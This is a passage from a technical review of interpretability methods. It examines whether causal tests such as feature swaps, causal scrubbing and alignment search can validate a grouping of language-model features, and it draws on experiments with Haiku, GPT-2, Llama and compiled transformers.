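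The researchers tried every ordered pair of entities in four domains. The prompts asked for the capital of the state containing a city, the author of the book featuring a character, the founder of the company that makes a product, or the first name of the artist who made a painting. Each domain has three fields: an input, an intermediate step and an answer (for US states, the city, the state and the capital). They could amplify the groups for one, two or all three fields, which gives seven combinations.

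A swap succeeded if the new answer appeared anywhere in the model's continuation, or if the continuation's first token was part of that answer. This rule is lenient, but Birardi and Paulo applied it to the controls too. Some controls were random sets of features drawn from outside every named group in the domain, with the same number of features in each layer as the groups. Others were sets of the most influential features, with the same total influence as the groups.

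| Share of successful swaps | US states | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Number of swaps* | 2,450 | 90 | 132 | 90 |
| **Named groups** | | | | |
| All three fields, factor 20 | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Best combination of fields for the domain, factor 20 | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| Best combination and factor for each swap | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
| **Controls** | | | | |
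| Random features, factor 20 | 4.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Random features, best of three sets and best factor | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Most influential features, best factor | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Two figures in the last row cover fewer swaps. The paintings figure covers 56 swaps, and the named groups succeeded on 16.1% of them. The paper reports 132 swaps for products, but its percentages match its counts only if there were 90. The named groups succeeded on 50% of those.

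The two random results for US states are also inconsistent, because the best of three random sets (0.7%) can't succeed less often than an average set (4.6%). The figures probably come from different scoring rules. Even if we use the higher one, named groups do far better than either control for states, books and products. The evidence for paintings is weak, because even the best combination of fields succeeded on only 6 of the 90 swaps with the factor fixed at 20.

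### How much did the search help?

The highest success rates come from choosing the best setting separately for each swap. The researchers tried all seven combinations of fields, starting with seven factors between 0.1 and 20. If none worked, they tried six more factors in the range where the model's output changed fastest.

Most of the gain came from the choice of fields. For US states, choosing the best combination of fields for each swap raised the success rate from 31.4% to 69.8%, and adjusting the factor added another 3 percentage points. Birardi and Paulo also tried larger factors of 50, 100 and 200 on 80 near misses and got no new successes.

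A swap counts toward the 72.8% if at least one setting works, so someone who had to choose a setting in advance would succeed less often. The rates for a single combination per domain are closer to what they could expect, although the researchers picked those combinations after seeing the results.

The named groups also had more chances to succeed than the controls, because they offered several combinations of fields to try, while each random set and each set of influential features could only be tried as a whole. For US states, if one random set succeeds on 4.6% of swaps, seven would succeed on at most 7 × 4.6%, or about 32%. The named groups succeeded on 69.8% with seven combinations at the same factor, so the number of tries can't explain the whole difference.

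Comparing the fields provides some evidence about the grouping itself. In the books domain, amplifying the groups for the book and the author succeeded on 66.7% of swaps, but adding the group for the character cut this to 5.6%. For US states, adding the city to the state and capital cut the rate from 43.6% to 31.5%. Birardi and Paulo explain that the input groups, character and city, represent what the model has read, while the other two fields in each domain represent what it should produce. So the choice of groups to amplify evidently matters, and the division between input features and the rest reflects a difference in what they do.

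### Suppressing an answer is easier than replacing it

Random sets rarely produced the new answer, but they were very good at removing the old one.

| Share of swaps in which the old answer disappeared | US states | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named groups, all three fields | 92.8% | 64.4% | 64.4% | 37.8% |
| Random features | 83.4% | 88.1% | 87.4% | 74.4% |

In three of the four domains, the random sets removed the original answer more often than the named groups did. Reversing or amplifying dozens of features can disrupt a model regardless of what those features represent. To replace the answer, an intervention also has to supply information about the new entity. The disappearance of "Austin" is therefore weak evidence for a group unless intervening on a random set of similar size doesn't remove the answer. The evidence is stronger if the intervention has a specific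 effect, as when inhibiting "Dallas" made Haiku name other state capitals.

Failed swaps can reveal that a group of features is mislabelled. When Birardi and Paulo tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, the model output "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of "Topeka", the capital. The "Kansas" features seem to represent cities in Kansas more than its capital. When they tried to replace Windows with Oculus, a maker of virtual-reality headsets, the model output "Rift", an Oculus product, instead of the founder's name. The groups they had labelled as the company apparently represented the product.

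Another experiment tested whether a few influential features could stand in for a whole set. For swaps to Facebook, amplifying all 67 features sometimes produced the founder's name, but amplifying only the top one, three, five or ten never did, even with larger factors. So the less influential features contribute something, but the experiment doesn't show that all 67 are needed, since it included no sets of 11 to 66 features.

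### Two groupings of the Dallas graph

The Dallas prompt is the only one of these targets with a published human grouping, so Birardi and Paulo used it to compare the human groups with their own. They started from prompts about each of the other 49 states and tried to make the model answer "Austin". For each starting state, they suppressed the same features in every condition (about 1,253 on average) and changed only which Texas features they amplified.

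| Features amplified | Successful swaps (of 49) | Average number amplified | Average total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic groups | 40 | 96.5 | 0.067 |
| Human groups | 38 | 4.0 | 0.014 |
| Top 10 by influence | 3 | 10 | 0.051 |
| Top 21 by influence | 3 | 21 | 0.073 |
| Top 100 by influence | 6 | 100 | 0.146 |
| Top 200 by influence | 1 | 200 | 0.197 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 | 3.4 | 0.004 |

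The automatic and human groups did about equally well, although the automatic grouping contains 458 features and the human one 21 (or 22, by another count in the paper). Both groups contain enough information about Texas to redirect the model. That two such different groupings passed this test suggests that it cannot identify the one correct grouping.

The result could mean that the human groups contain the core of the mechanism and the automatic groups add many features that do little. It could also mean that the automatic groups are nearly complete, and the human groups work because a few strongly amplified features can drive the rest. The number of successful swaps is compatible with either explanation.

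The last row is the paper's closest thing to a test of the grouping. It keeps the features from the human grouping but shuffles the group labels among them, so a setting such as "state and capital" amplifies features that the human annotator put in other groups. None of these swaps worked, so the success of the human groups seems to depend on which features have the "Texas" and "Austin" labels. But the shuffled sets had less than a third of the influence of the original ones, which could also explain their failure. A better test would shuffle the labels many times and keep only the shuffled sets with influence similar to the originals.

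Birardi and Paulo first tested the most influential features with their automatic labels attached, which let them search over fields in the usual way. With the top 21, 100 and 200 features, this search succeeded for 63%, 69% and 82% of the starting states. When they removed the labels and amplified all the features at once, the rates fell to 6%, 12% and 2%. They treat the second run as the fair control because it tests influence alone. The higher rates in the first run suggest that the labels helped them pick useful subsets, though having seven tries instead of one must have helped too.

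### Comparisons with rival groupings

Birardi and Paulo did not run their swaps on rival groupings of the same features, such as the output of a standard clustering algorithm. The 2025 version of the paper compares rival groupings only by how coherent they are. Birardi took 39 features from the graph for the Michael Jordan prompt and grouped them in three ways.

| Grouping | Members most active on the same token | Similarity of activation patterns | Silhouette |
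|---|---|---|---|
| Probe prompting | 0.425 | 0.762 | 0.124 |
| Clustering by cosine similarity | 0.183 | 0.130 | −0.386 |
| Clustering by layer | 0.301 | 0.415 | 0.707 |

Probe prompting scores best on the first two measures, but it forms its groups partly from the tokens on which features are most active and from their activity patterns. The comparison therefore favours it, just as the silhouette score favours an algorithm that clusters by the same distances the score uses. Clustering by layer scores best on the silhouette for a similar reason.

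Birardi also reports two scores that measure how much of the graph the selected features account for. One is the share of the influence from the prompt to the answer that passes through them, and the other is the share of the nodes' inputs that they explain. These were about 0.49 and 0.81 for all three groupings. All three use the same 39 features, so the scores had to be nearly the same, and Birardi notes that they can't show which grouping is better.

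Many interventions cannot show whether features were divided into the right groups. If a researcher amplifies the "Texas" and "Say (Austin)" groups together by the same factor, moving a feature from one group to the other would change the diagram but not the intervention. The intervention's success can therefore support only the combined set.

### Controls that test the grouping

An intervention can test a boundary between groups only if it changes the features on each side differently. Suppose a model has four features. Features $t_1$ and $t_2$ are both 1 when the state is Texas and 0 when it is California. Features $c_1$ and $c_2$ are both 1 when the prompt is about the state's capital and 0 when it is about the largest city. Later layers use only the sums $t_1 + t_2$ and $c_1 + c_2$.

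The base prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the source prompt asks for the largest city in the state containing Oakland. Interchange interventions on different sets of features give these results:

| Features changed | $t_1 + t_2$ | $c_1 + c_2$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0 | 0 | Los Angeles |
| $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 0 | 2 | Sacramento |
| $t_1$ and $c_1$ | 1 | 1 | Unclear |

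The first result doesn't depend on how we group the features, but the other two do, because only the correct grouping lets us change the state without changing the request.

A researcher could turn this into a control by regrouping the same features at random. The random groups would match the original ones in size, be similar in layer and influence, and go through the same tests. If the original grouping did better than all 999 random groupings, that would be good evidence that its boundaries matter. If many random groupings did as well, the original's success would come from the features and not from how the researcher had divided them.

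Random regrouping changes many memberships at once, so it can't show which boundary is right. To test a particular boundary, a researcher could swap single features between neighbouring groups. They might swap a "Texas" feature with a "say Austin" feature from a similar layer, then repeat the replacement of Texas with California. If the original groups are right, the swap should weaken the replacement and disturb the group that was supposed to stay fixed. If nothing changes, the experiment gives no reason to put either feature in one group rather than the other.

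Researchers can test whether a group contains more than one variable by changing each half of it separately. With a group of "Texas" features, they would measure the effect of each half on several downstream targets, because measuring only one could miss a difference between the halves. If one half affects answers about capitals and the other affects answers about senators, the group should probably be two groups.

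### Causal scrubbing and circular features

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, is a general way to design such tests. The researcher writes down a hypothesis about what each part of a model represents, then replaces each part's activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. If a part is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement activations can come from any input. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

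For example, if the "Texas" group represents only the state, then copying its values from a question about Houston into the question about Dallas should leave the answer "Austin" unchanged. If the model stops answering "Austin", the group must carry other information that later layers use.

A stricter version would take half of the group's values from a question about Houston and the other half from one about San Antonio. This can expose members that carry different information, but it can mislead when a dictionary has split a concept. In the earlier split pair, $c$ is active on Texan cities and $d$ on Texan senators, and later layers use $c + d$. If we take $c$ from a text about a senator and $d$ from a text about a city, both values are zero. The model would then behave as if neither text had been about Texas, even though the pair is a correct group. The test is fair only if the researcher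 uses the group's summary, here $c + d$, to predict the effect of the mixed values.

A group can also be a real unit that takes more than one number to describe. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) clustered sparse autoencoder features by the similarity of their directions. When they reconstructed GPT-2's activations from one cluster's features, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and another cluster did the same for the months. A position on a circle needs two coordinates, so a single weighted sum of the features would lose information. Looking at the features one at a time would also miss the circle.

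Engels and colleagues then studied two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. They fitted a circle to the models' activations and moved the representation of one day to the position of another, which often changed the answer to match. These interventions are good evidence that the models use the circle, but weaker evidence for the exact clusters, because the researchers intervened on the fitted circle and not on a chosen set of dictionary features.

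### How certain is a success rate?

Interpretability papers often report success rates without margins of error. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides a way to add them. The researcher first states which inputs and which interventions the claim covers, then scores each test between 0 and 1. If they fix the number of tests $n$ in advance and choose them at random, the true average lies within

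$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured average with probability at least $1 - \delta$. For 49 tests and 95% confidence, the margin is about 19 percentage points. If we treat the 49 Dallas swaps as a random sample of similar swaps, the success rates of 82% and 78% are therefore far too close to show that either grouping is better. A margin of 5 points would take 738 tests.

This formula is valid only if the researcher doesn't look at the results along the way and stop when they seem good. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often the researcher checks. One kind works like a series of bets against each possible value $m$ of the true average. After scores $B_1, \dots, B_n$, a starting stake of 1 has become

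$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_t (B_t - m)\big),$$

where the size of each bet, $\lambda_t$, can depend only on earlier results. If $m$ really is the average, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The researcher can therefore reject any $m$ for which it does. This method needs fewer tests when the scores vary little. In Asiaee's experiments, it usually cut the number by a factor of 10 to 30.

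A researcher can compare two groupings by running both on the same inputs and interventions and analysing the differences. Asiaee does this for two ways of compressing a network that recognises handwritten digits. The measured difference was 3.3 percentage points. A simple bound gave a margin of 6.7 points, too wide to tell the methods apart, while the betting method gave a margin of 1.6 points. The same design would also work for comparing the original supernodes with randomly regrouped ones.

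Asiaee also lets researchers search for failures by choosing tests that seem likely to fail, provided they give those tests less weight in the average so that the result still describes the original set of interventions. In one case with a high success rate, choosing tests this way roughly doubled the number needed to confirm the rate (131 instead of 64), so the approach is more useful for finding failures than for confirming successes.

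A researcher who compares $K$ candidates and reports the best one can correct for this by replacing $\delta$ with $\delta/K$. The correction would work for someone who chose one combination of fields for a whole domain. But Birardi and Paulo chose a new setting for each swap after seeing which ones worked, so the correction would not turn their figure of 72.8% into an estimate for settings chosen in advance. To get such an estimate, they could use some pairs to develop a rule for choosing settings and test it on other pairs.

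The choice of interventions can greatly change the result. One of Asiaee's compressed networks agreed with the original in 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of receiving its value from another image, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, a "Texas" group could pass a test that replaces it with "California" at ordinary strength but fail one that amplifies it twentyfold.

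Asiaee also tested sets of attention heads in GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". The score measures how much of the model's preference for the right name returns when a researcher restores those heads' normal activations in a run on an altered prompt. A set of 3 heads recovered 96.4% of the preference, and a set of 13 recovered 97.2%. Using the betting method, Asiaee confirmed that both sets recover at least 95%, after 840 tests for the smaller set and 357 for the larger one. Very different sets can therefore pass the same test, as the two groupings of the Dallas graph did. Asiaee says that such guarantees concern the accuracy of the score and can't establish whether an explanation has captured the right causal structure.

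## Can a wrong grouping pass a causal test?

A grouping that passes a causal test may still be wrong, and other groupings may pass the same test. Researchers have found perfect scores for networks that can't do the task, thousands of conflicting explanations for one tiny network, and interventions that work by a route the model doesn't normally use. Most of these results concern algorithms or directions, and only some carry over to supernodes.

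### A flexible enough map fits any algorithm

An alignment map re-describes a network's activations as new variables, which researchers can then swap between inputs. Most researchers use a linear map, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function. Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on the function, interchange interventions can't rule out any algorithm for the task. They make five assumptions:

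- The possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite, as all possible texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own place, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
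- The network gives the right answer on every input.

All but the last of these assumptions are fairly mild for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if we ignore rounding.

We can illustrate the proof with questions about state capitals and an algorithm that has a variable for the state. There are far more real numbers than texts, so we can design a map that gives each new variable a different value for every prompt. Each variable's value then identifies the whole prompt, so a lookup table can turn it into the right state, and we can call any of the variables "state".

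Suppose we take "state" from a prompt about Oakland and the other variables from a prompt about Dallas. No prompt produces this combination, so we can choose which activations the map converts it back into. We choose activations that make the network answer "Sacramento", which exist by the third assumption. If we do this for every possible combination, the algorithm gets a perfect score. But that score comes from our choice of map, and a different map could give a perfect score to an absurd algorithm that first sorts cities by the length of their names.

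### Perfect scores on untrained models

The proof shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps and tested them on new examples. They compared a non-linear map with a linear map and an identity map. The identity map leaves the neurons unchanged, so the only choice is which neurons belong to each variable.

The first task was a version of the shapes task, in which a network decides whether two pairs both match or both differ. With linear maps, accuracy fell substantially in the last of three layers, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. But with non-linear maps, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on networks with random weights.

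An algorithm that copies the first input into a variable was harder to fit, scoring about 50% with every kind of map. A non-linear map could reach 99%, but only on the 1,000 examples used to train it. The map in the proof may be too complicated to learn in practice.

The second task used sentences like the one about Mary and John, where the model has to name the person who receives something. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but non-linear maps matched a simple algorithm to models of every size, and the match was perfect for versions with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover the versions with random weights, because they don't solve the task.

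In these experiments, the same names appeared in the training and test sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for testing, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model but still scored perfectly on the trained one. A linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. So the perfect score on the random model seems to have depended on testing the map with names from its training sentences.

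Sutter and colleagues also trained small networks to use one of two algorithms for the same logic problem. With identity or linear maps, the algorithm a network was trained to use scored about 100%, while the other scored about 75% in one network and 65% in the other. In half of the test cases, the swap should have left the answer unchanged, so an intervention that did nothing would have scored 50%. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 100%, so the test no longer showed which one the network used.

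*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* describes the problem of choosing which maps a causal test may use to match a model's activations to variables. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the model encodes in some other way, while one who allows any map can confirm almost anything. The paper identifies no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

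### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

Even without such flexible maps, many explanations can fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They searched in two directions. First, they found 85 circuits, meaning subsets of the neurons and connections that give the right answers when everything else is removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose values were consistent with those of the neurons feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

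Next, they started with an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that matched its intermediate steps. There are 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates within the network's depth, and they tested two of them. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, some for each algorithm.

Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. Most of the explanations they found conflict in this sense, though some of the circuits may differ only by a part that does nothing.

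The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

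Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations that fit it, although the effect levelled off after four gates. A language model uses the same features for many tasks, so fewer explanations might fit it than fit a network that computes only XOR. Nobody can check this by enumerating every possible explanation, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

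### The dispute over dormant pathways

In 2023, Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which trains a linear map to find a direction in a network that represents a given variable from a simpler model. If the direction represents that variable, patching along it should change the network's output as the simpler model predicts. Later that year, Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't use it to carry the variable.

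They illustrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output using three neurons:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3.$$

The third neuron carries the input to the output. The first also copies the input, but nothing uses that copy, so the first and third neurons are an echo pair. Makelov and colleagues call the second neuron dormant because it is always zero but would affect the output if it changed.

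To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, we shift the activations until their component along $v$ matches that of another input with activations $h'$:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \big((h' - h) \cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Suppose the input is 1 and we patch from an input of 5 along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for an input of 5, so the patch appears to succeed perfectly, although neither neuron normally affects the output. The first neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the patch transfers part of that difference to the second neuron, which changes the output.

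Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 on the sentences about Mary and John. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names in an MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and another in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. Both directions have a part that doesn't affect the relevant later computation, so Makelov and colleagues also tested each direction without that part. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that the patched model prefers the wrong name on average.

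| What the patch changed | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by training | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

Replacing all of the MLP layer's activations slightly increased the model's confidence in the right answer. If the layer carried the order of the names, this replacement should have had a large effect too. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers. In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, they found misleading directions that could make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

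In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so finding such a part in a direction is not a sign of error. They also note that the patches in the MLP layer changed GPT-2's prediction in at most 4.2% of cases. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, since their own work on another language model, Alpaca, reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, noting that several components often contribute to the same task, so one component can matter without changing the top answer.

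Wu and colleagues also applied the test of removing the ignored part to the third neuron in the small network, which is clearly the right answer there. They found that only 20% of the effect remained. However, this figure depends on whether we rescale the remaining direction to length one. The outputs for the example above are:

| Direction | Full patch | Ignored part removed | Removed and rescaled |
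|---|---|---|---|
| Third neuron | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |
| First and second neurons together | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |

Rescaling completely removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues say it would make the loss larger. Their broader criticism still holds, because neither version of the test distinguishes the misleading direction from others. The output depends only on $2h_2 + h_3$, so the part of any direction that affects the output points the same way. The test could be more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 dimensions.

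Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction artificial in the small network, because rotating the axes gives the misleading direction the third neuron's role. They argue that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components. The two sides evidently had similar views, since Atticus Geiger co-wrote the reply and is also listed as an author on a 2024 version of the paper, which Sutter and colleagues cite.

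### Steering a group beyond its normal range

This effect is a problem for strong steering. Makelov and colleagues call a part of a model dormant if it has almost no effect when set to the values it has on other ordinary inputs, but a large effect at some other value. Multiplying features by 8 or 20 could easily push a dormant part to such a value.

Suppose a feature's activation never exceeds 5 on ordinary text, and a later feature responds only to the amount by which that activation exceeds 10. Ablating the first feature on ordinary text would not affect the later one. Multiplying the first feature's activation by 20 could raise it from 5 to 100 and strongly activate the later feature. A researcher who ran only the second experiment might wrongly conclude that the model normally uses this connection.

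In Birardi and Paulo's experiments, random features amplified by the same factor rarely produced the new answer, so large factors alone can't explain why their named groups succeeded. But features related to Sacramento may also have dormant effects related to Sacramento, which random features would lack. Repeating the swaps with values that the features take on real prompts would help show whether these dormant effects explain the result.

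The test result also depends on how a researcher changes the group. If we treat the first two neurons in the small network as a group and copy both values from the other input, the activations become (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1. This correctly shows that the group has no effect. The misleading result appears only when we shift both neurons along a shared direction, which gives the second neuron a value it never normally has. Raising a supernode's total activation and dividing the increase among its members could lead to the same mistake.

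### How much freedom does a grouping allow?

The theorem about flexible maps does not apply directly to supernodes, because a researcher who groups features takes them as fixed and can't redesign each one to identify the whole prompt. The researcher also usually summarises each group with something simple, such as a sum. This is most like using Sutter and colleagues' identity map, which generally gave the lowest scores and could distinguish the two logic algorithms.

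A researcher can still regain some freedom by trying several dictionaries, pruning thresholds and layers, or by using a complicated summary that encodes every member's value in one number. The more of these choices they make after seeing test results, the weaker the evidence from a high score.

Méloux and colleagues' results are more directly relevant because matching algorithms to groups of neurons tests much the same kind of claim that researchers make with a supernode diagram. The team found many perfect matches without using an elaborate map.

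There are also a great many groupings to choose from. Three features have five partitions: all together, all apart, or any one of the three on its own with the other two together. If $B_n$ is the number of partitions of $n$ features, then

$$B_{n+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} B_k, \qquad B_0 = 1.$$

The number of ways to partition $n$ features into groups is $B_n$. If one more feature is added, some number $k$ of the original features will not share its group. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose those $k$ features and $B_k$ ways to partition them, so $B_{n+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k} B_k$. Ten features have 115,975 partitions, and twenty have about 52 trillion. The hand-made Dallas grouping is one of about 3.8 trillion ways to divide 21 features into five groups.

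Most of these groupings are implausible, but an algorithm that searches for the highest score may evaluate many of them. If each wrong grouping of ten features had a one in 1,000 chance of passing a test, about 116 would pass. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known case of this problem in 2009, when neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number.

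Correcting for chance is fairly easy in principle. With Asiaee's formula, measuring the success rates of all 115,975 groupings to within 5 percentage points takes about 3,070 tests per grouping, roughly four times as many as measuring just one grouping would take. But this correction removes only groupings that pass by luck. Méloux and colleagues' XOR network has only four possible inputs, apart from some added noise, so its many perfect matches are probably not due to luck, and more data of the same kind would probably not eliminate them.

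### Do the proposed remedies work?

When more than one explanation fits, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends a remedy that depends on the cause. If the researcher allows too many kinds of explanation, it recommends allowing fewer. If the network contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone, it recommends running more varied interventions.

A test of a grouping allows fewer explanations if the features, the summary and the number of groups are fixed beforehand. This makes a pass stronger evidence, but the restrictions need some justification too. Sutter and colleagues found that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the maps had learned some of the task themselves. A useful check is to run the same search on a network with some or all of its weights randomised and see how high the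 score gets.

Testing on unseen inputs is a good way to catch maps or groupings that only fit the original examples, as the experiment with new names showed. Chang and colleagues use three separate sets of input pairs: one to find candidate locations, one to choose settings, and one for the final score. Someone studying the "Texas" group could choose its members using questions about Dallas and Houston, then test them on questions about El Paso. But if two groupings lead to the same predictions for every input under a given kind of intervention, testing that kind of intervention on new inputs can't distinguish them.

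When two groupings pass the same causal test, researchers can distinguish them with a new kind of intervention that targets where they disagree. For example, if one grouping puts a feature in "Texas" and another puts it in "say Austin", they could replace the values of the other "Texas" features with values from a prompt about California, once with the disputed feature replaced too and once without. Méloux and colleagues also suggest stricter tests based on causal abstraction, which require an explanation to account for every part of the network, with a causal reason for any part it leaves out. This would help with groupings that leave most of a graph's features ungrouped.

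Preferring simpler explanations has limited use in choosing between groupings. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity could not single out one explanation, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different one. The simplest grouping puts every feature in one group, which explains nothing about the steps between input and output. A researcher therefore has to decide how much accuracy to give up for each group they remove, which is as hard to justify as deciding how flexible a map should be. Simplicity is more useful for small decisions, such as dropping a feature from a group when it has no effect in any test.

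The remaining option is to accept several groupings. Physicists accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which use different terms but make the same predictions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly treats explanations as models that are useful if they support prediction and control.

Two different groupings can pass the same causal tests. If they differ only in detail, both may be correct. For example, one diagram might have separate groups for Texan cities and Texan senators, while another combines them into "Texas". Both are compatible if the finer groups affect the answer only through their combined value. Groupings that put the same feature in different steps are harder to reconcile, because they usually predict different results for some intervention. Until someone runs that intervention, both groupings are hypotheses, even if each has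 a perfect score on the tests so far.

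## How do the criteria perform when the right answer is known?

Nobody knows the correct grouping of a language model's features, so it is hard to tell whether a criterion for choosing groupings works. Researchers can test the criterion on networks whose computational units they already know, which they make by compiling a program into a transformer's weights or by training a network to follow a given causal structure. A weaker test uses an ordinary language model on a task with an obvious intermediate step and assumes that the model computes that step.

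### Programs compiled into transformers

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The compiler implements operations on individual tokens as MLPs and operations that move information between tokens as attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

One of their programs computes, at each position, what share of the tokens so far are the letter "x". An MLP marks each "x", and an attention head averages the marks. The compiled model has 14 residual dimensions: 12 for the input, one for the mark and one for the running share. We therefore know which dimensions belong to which variable.

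Compiled models are unusually tidy, with mostly zero weights and no overlap between variables. To make them more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a matrix to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The "x" program still worked with six dimensions. With eight, the matrix kept the mark and the running share and dropped input tokens that the program doesn't need. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which activations vary most, did not do this.

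Compressing a model can also change how it computes, and therefore the right answer, with little effect on its output. A compressed model for sorting numbers was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original. The original uses a separate dimension for each position a number could be sorted into. The compressed model seems to store the position as an amount along a single dimension.

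### Networks trained to follow a structure

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 small transformers with known circuits. To make one, they assigned each variable of a program to an attention head or MLP in a new network. They then ran the same interchange interventions on the program and the network, and trained the network to match the program's outputs.

After this training, the networks matched the program on every validation swap, but parts assigned to no variable still affected the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swapped an unassigned part. With this penalty, the unassigned parts had little or no effect.

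The same problem could affect a test of supernodes. Even if the "Texas" and "capital" groups passed every swap, a researcher would still have to swap the ungrouped features.

Testing on known circuits can also reveal differences between methods that otherwise look equally good. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of their networks to compare methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits that people had worked out by hand, had found little difference between the two. But Gupta and colleagues' networks can't yet be used to test groupings of features, because each variable occupies a whole head, MLP or layer.

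### Specified variables in ordinary language models

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark that uses ordinary language models and specifies variables that a model might compute. The variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question, whether to carry a one in two-digit addition, and the city's country, continent or language in questions about cities.

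One method in the benchmark searches for the group of features with the best causal score by learning which features to swap for a given variable. Mueller and colleagues tried it with neurons (here, the coordinates of the model's hidden vector), principal components and sparse autoencoder features. They also tested distributed alignment search, which learns new directions, and a baseline that swaps the whole vector. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy at the best layer of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent.

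| What the intervention swaps | Answer position | Carry | Country | Continent | Language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned directions | 91 | 65 | 64 | 83 | 70 |
| Selected neurons | 73 | 58 | 59 | 80 | 64 |
| Selected principal components | 74 | 56 | 54 | 74 | 57 |
| Selected dictionary features | 65 | 55 | 57 | 72 | 57 |
| Whole vector | 68 | 45 | 53 | 62 | 57 |

Learned directions do best, as we would expect, since only this method fits the features themselves to the variable. Dictionary features do worse than neurons on all five variables. The search could choose any set of dictionary features, so a bad rule for grouping them can't explain the result. Either the dictionaries lack suitable features for these variables, or the search failed to find the best set.

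Some of these scores are also less impressive than they look. Half of the city questions ask about an attribute that the swap should not change, so an intervention with no effect would be right about half the time. When the variable was the final answer to a multiple-choice question, swapping the whole vector scored 100% at the best layer. That test doesn't require a group to separate one variable from another, so a group that contains everything can pass it.

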